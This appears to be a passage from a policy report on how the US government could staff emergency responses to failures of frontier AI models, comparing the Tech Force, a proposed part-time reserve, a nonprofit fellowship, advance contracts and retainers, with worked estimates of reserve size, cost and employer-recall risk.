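The Tech Force also recruits mainly early-career engineers to modernise agencies' systems. Few of them will have experience finding hidden behaviour in a frontier model. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reports that OPM plans separate tracks for particular departments. A track for AI incident response would make the programme much more useful in an emergency.

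### A part-time Tech Force and Horizon's fellowship

The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve for people who want to keep their private-sector careers. Members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million for their pay and clearances, though the institute thinks the defence secretary could start a smaller version under existing law.

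The $100 million seems large for an emergency reserve but reasonable for regular part-time work. A member who worked all 130 days at the 2025 pay ceiling would cost about $86,000, including an initial Top Secret clearance, so the money would cover roughly 1,160 members.

Horizon, a nonprofit that places fellows in government, launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026. The program aims to move experienced technical and policy people into federal offices quickly, because too few government staff know how to respond to fast-moving AI security problems. The fellows would already be working in government when an emergency began, so they could help agencies choose and direct reservists.

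| | Size | Legal basis | Funding | Terms | People in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Not announced | Presidential memorandum | None of its own at launch | On call; members keep outside jobs, according to the draft site | None known by early December 2026 |
| US Tech Force | Goal of 1,000 in the first cohort | OPM programme | Agencies pay the salaries | Full-time for one or two years | About 500 in November 2026 |
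| Tech Force Reserve (proposed) | Not specified | Existing rules on special government employees | $100 million proposed | Up to 130 days a year | None |
| Horizon's fellowship | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Fast placement in federal offices | Not confirmed |

The America First Policy Institute also wants Congress to spend $50 million to pay a third of each Tech Force salary. For 1,000 people that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. The subsidy would encourage agencies to take people on, but it wouldn't help them issue passes and computers faster.

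### Advance contracts and retainers

An agency that wants help from organisations can sign "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contracts with one or more suppliers. It promises to buy a minimum amount, without fixing how much more it will want or when, and places an order whenever it needs work.

Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that a new contract of this kind usually takes several months or more to set up, but an order under it takes a few weeks to two months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has long used such contracts for disasters to avoid relying on rushed purchases without full competition.

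Even a few weeks would be too slow for the operators in the power-grid scenario, who have to decide within days whether to switch off their defences. Agencies could save time by placing a small order for an exercise each year. They would give their contracting staff practice and find out whether the supplier still employed the people it had promised.

A contract with several suppliers can hold prices down, because they compete for each order, and can avoid dependence on one company. This works less well for frontier AI, which has only a handful of possible suppliers, one of which may have built the model that failed.

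Under a retainer, an agency pays specific experts to be available. O'Brien and colleagues call this a "zero-hour" arrangement, in which the expert gets a clearance in advance, keeps their usual job and does no government work until the agency calls. A retainer should be faster than ordering work from a company that still has to choose its staff, and it suits rare skills. If only ten people in the country can do a particular kind of search inside a model, the agency should have two or three of them on retainer.

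Agencies also need to decide in advance who will check the contractors' work. Federal guidance tells them to have a process for reviewing contractors' decisions, with an official giving final approval where necessary. This review is especially important when one contractor evaluates another, such as when a nonprofit checks a developer's repair.

Some agencies could instead use "other transaction" agreements, which the government relied on for COVID-19 vaccines. A single agreement can cover a group of companies, universities and nonprofits. But all its terms are negotiable, so it can take longer to sign than an ordinary contract. Because these agreements are for research and prototypes, their best use might be to build a secure system for examining failed models.

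The cheapest improvement is to find out which existing contractors have relevant skills and add emergency clauses to future contracts. O'Brien and colleagues think agencies could begin redirecting suitable contractors within months, without waiting for Congress.

### How many members a reserve needs

A reserve has to be much larger than the team it is meant to supply, because some members won't be free and others won't have the right skills. If an emergency needs *n* people, a share *a* of the members can get away from their jobs, and a share *m* have the right skills, then:

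members needed = *n* ÷ (*a* × *m*)

Suppose an emergency response needs 40 people, half the reserve's members are available, and 60% have the right skills. The reserve then needs 40 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or about 134 members. Of those, 67 would be available, and about 40 of the 67 would have the right skills. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has called up an AI reserve and measured them.

The number of members the reserve needs depends on the skills the emergency requires. If only 30% of members had the right skills, perhaps because the reserve had recruited model evaluators and the problem was in the hardware, it would need 267 members.

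Even if the shares are right, a reserve of 134 members would produce 40 useful people only on average. If each member's availability were independent of the others', the chance of getting at least 40 would be only slightly better than even. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 165 members.

The formula also assumes that employers would release members with the right skills as readily as other members. They may be less willing to, because they need those skills themselves. If only 30% of the suitable members were available, the reserve would need 223 people.

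It is also a problem if a single employer recalls its staff, most obviously when its own model has failed. The table shows the effect on a reserve of 134 if one employer withdraws all of its staff and the other inputs stay the same.

| Members from that employer | Members left | Useful people available | Reserve size needed to still get 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (10%) | 121 | 36 | 149 |
| 34 (25%) | 100 | 30 | 178 |
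| 54 (40%) | 80 | 24 | 223 |

A limit of 10% per employer would keep the loss from any one employer's recall to about four useful people. But several employers may recall their staff at once to check their own models. If half of the 134 members worked for frontier developers and were all recalled, only 20 useful people would remain. The reserve also needs a limit on the combined share of members from frontier developers.

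Finding even 134 members could be difficult. The narrow count of AI safety specialists outside the US government came to about 550 worldwide. If half of them are in the United States, the reserve would need to sign up nearly half of those US-based specialists, even before excluding non-citizens. The count is incomplete, so the reserve might still find enough members, but it would have to recruit well beyond the organisations that specialise in AI safety.

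It should also check for people who appear on more than one list. A researcher could be a reservist, work for a nonprofit with an advance contract and be on retainer to another agency. Three agencies might then be counting on her for the same week.

### Cost and idle clearances

A rough budget suggests that the reserve would cost a modest amount, though critics could reasonably object to paying for one that may never be called up. If all 134 members trained for ten days a year at $625 a day, and an office of ten people ran the programme at $350,000 each, the figure IFP uses for technical staff at CAISI, the total would be about $4.3 million a year.

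| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Training pay | $0.84 million |
| Clearances | About $0.7 million |
| Programme office | $3.5 million |
| Total | About $5 million |

Calling up 40 people for 60 days would add $1.5 million in pay. Employing 40 specialists permanently would cost about $14 million a year at the same $350,000 each. The permanent staff would do useful work all year, though, so the reserve is cheaper mainly because it provides much less work.

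Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists argues that the government needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers and must have skilled staff of its own to spot weaknesses. She is right that a reserve can't do that work. But the reserve's small budget makes it easier to afford both a reserve and permanent staff, unless politicians treat the reserve as a reason to cut permanent posts.

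Unused clearances are a smaller concern, because the reserve's 134 cases would add about 0.1% to a clearance queue of more than 120,000. They can lapse, however, so at least one exercise a year should include classified information.

### Employers and industry influence

A more serious objection is that employers may refuse to release people. A right to return to their jobs, like the one military reservists have, would protect members who agree to serve. A law could also require employers to release them, but some companies might then discourage their staff from joining.

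A written agreement with each employer is probably a better start. A company with ten reservists might promise to release at least three within 48 hours, unless the emergency involved its own model. The reserve could then base *a* on those promises and test the promises in an unannounced exercise. A company that failed the test could lose some of its places to another employer.

Industry could also gain too much influence over the government through a reserve. The Tech Force already works with Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce and Snowflake, and takes its managers from the private sector. Kupor has held up Palantir as an example for agencies to follow. Such ties may be harmless in a programme to modernise old software, but reservists would advise on whether a company's product was safe. They would also learn how officials make decisions in a crisis, which their employers would find valuable.

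Recusal deals with the clearest cases, but not with a team drawn mostly from a few developers, whose members may all doubt that a model like their own could be dangerous. The limits on members from each employer and from developers as a group would help with this as well as with recalls. OPM could also publish how many reservists each company supplies, without naming the reservists, so that outsiders could see if one company had too many.
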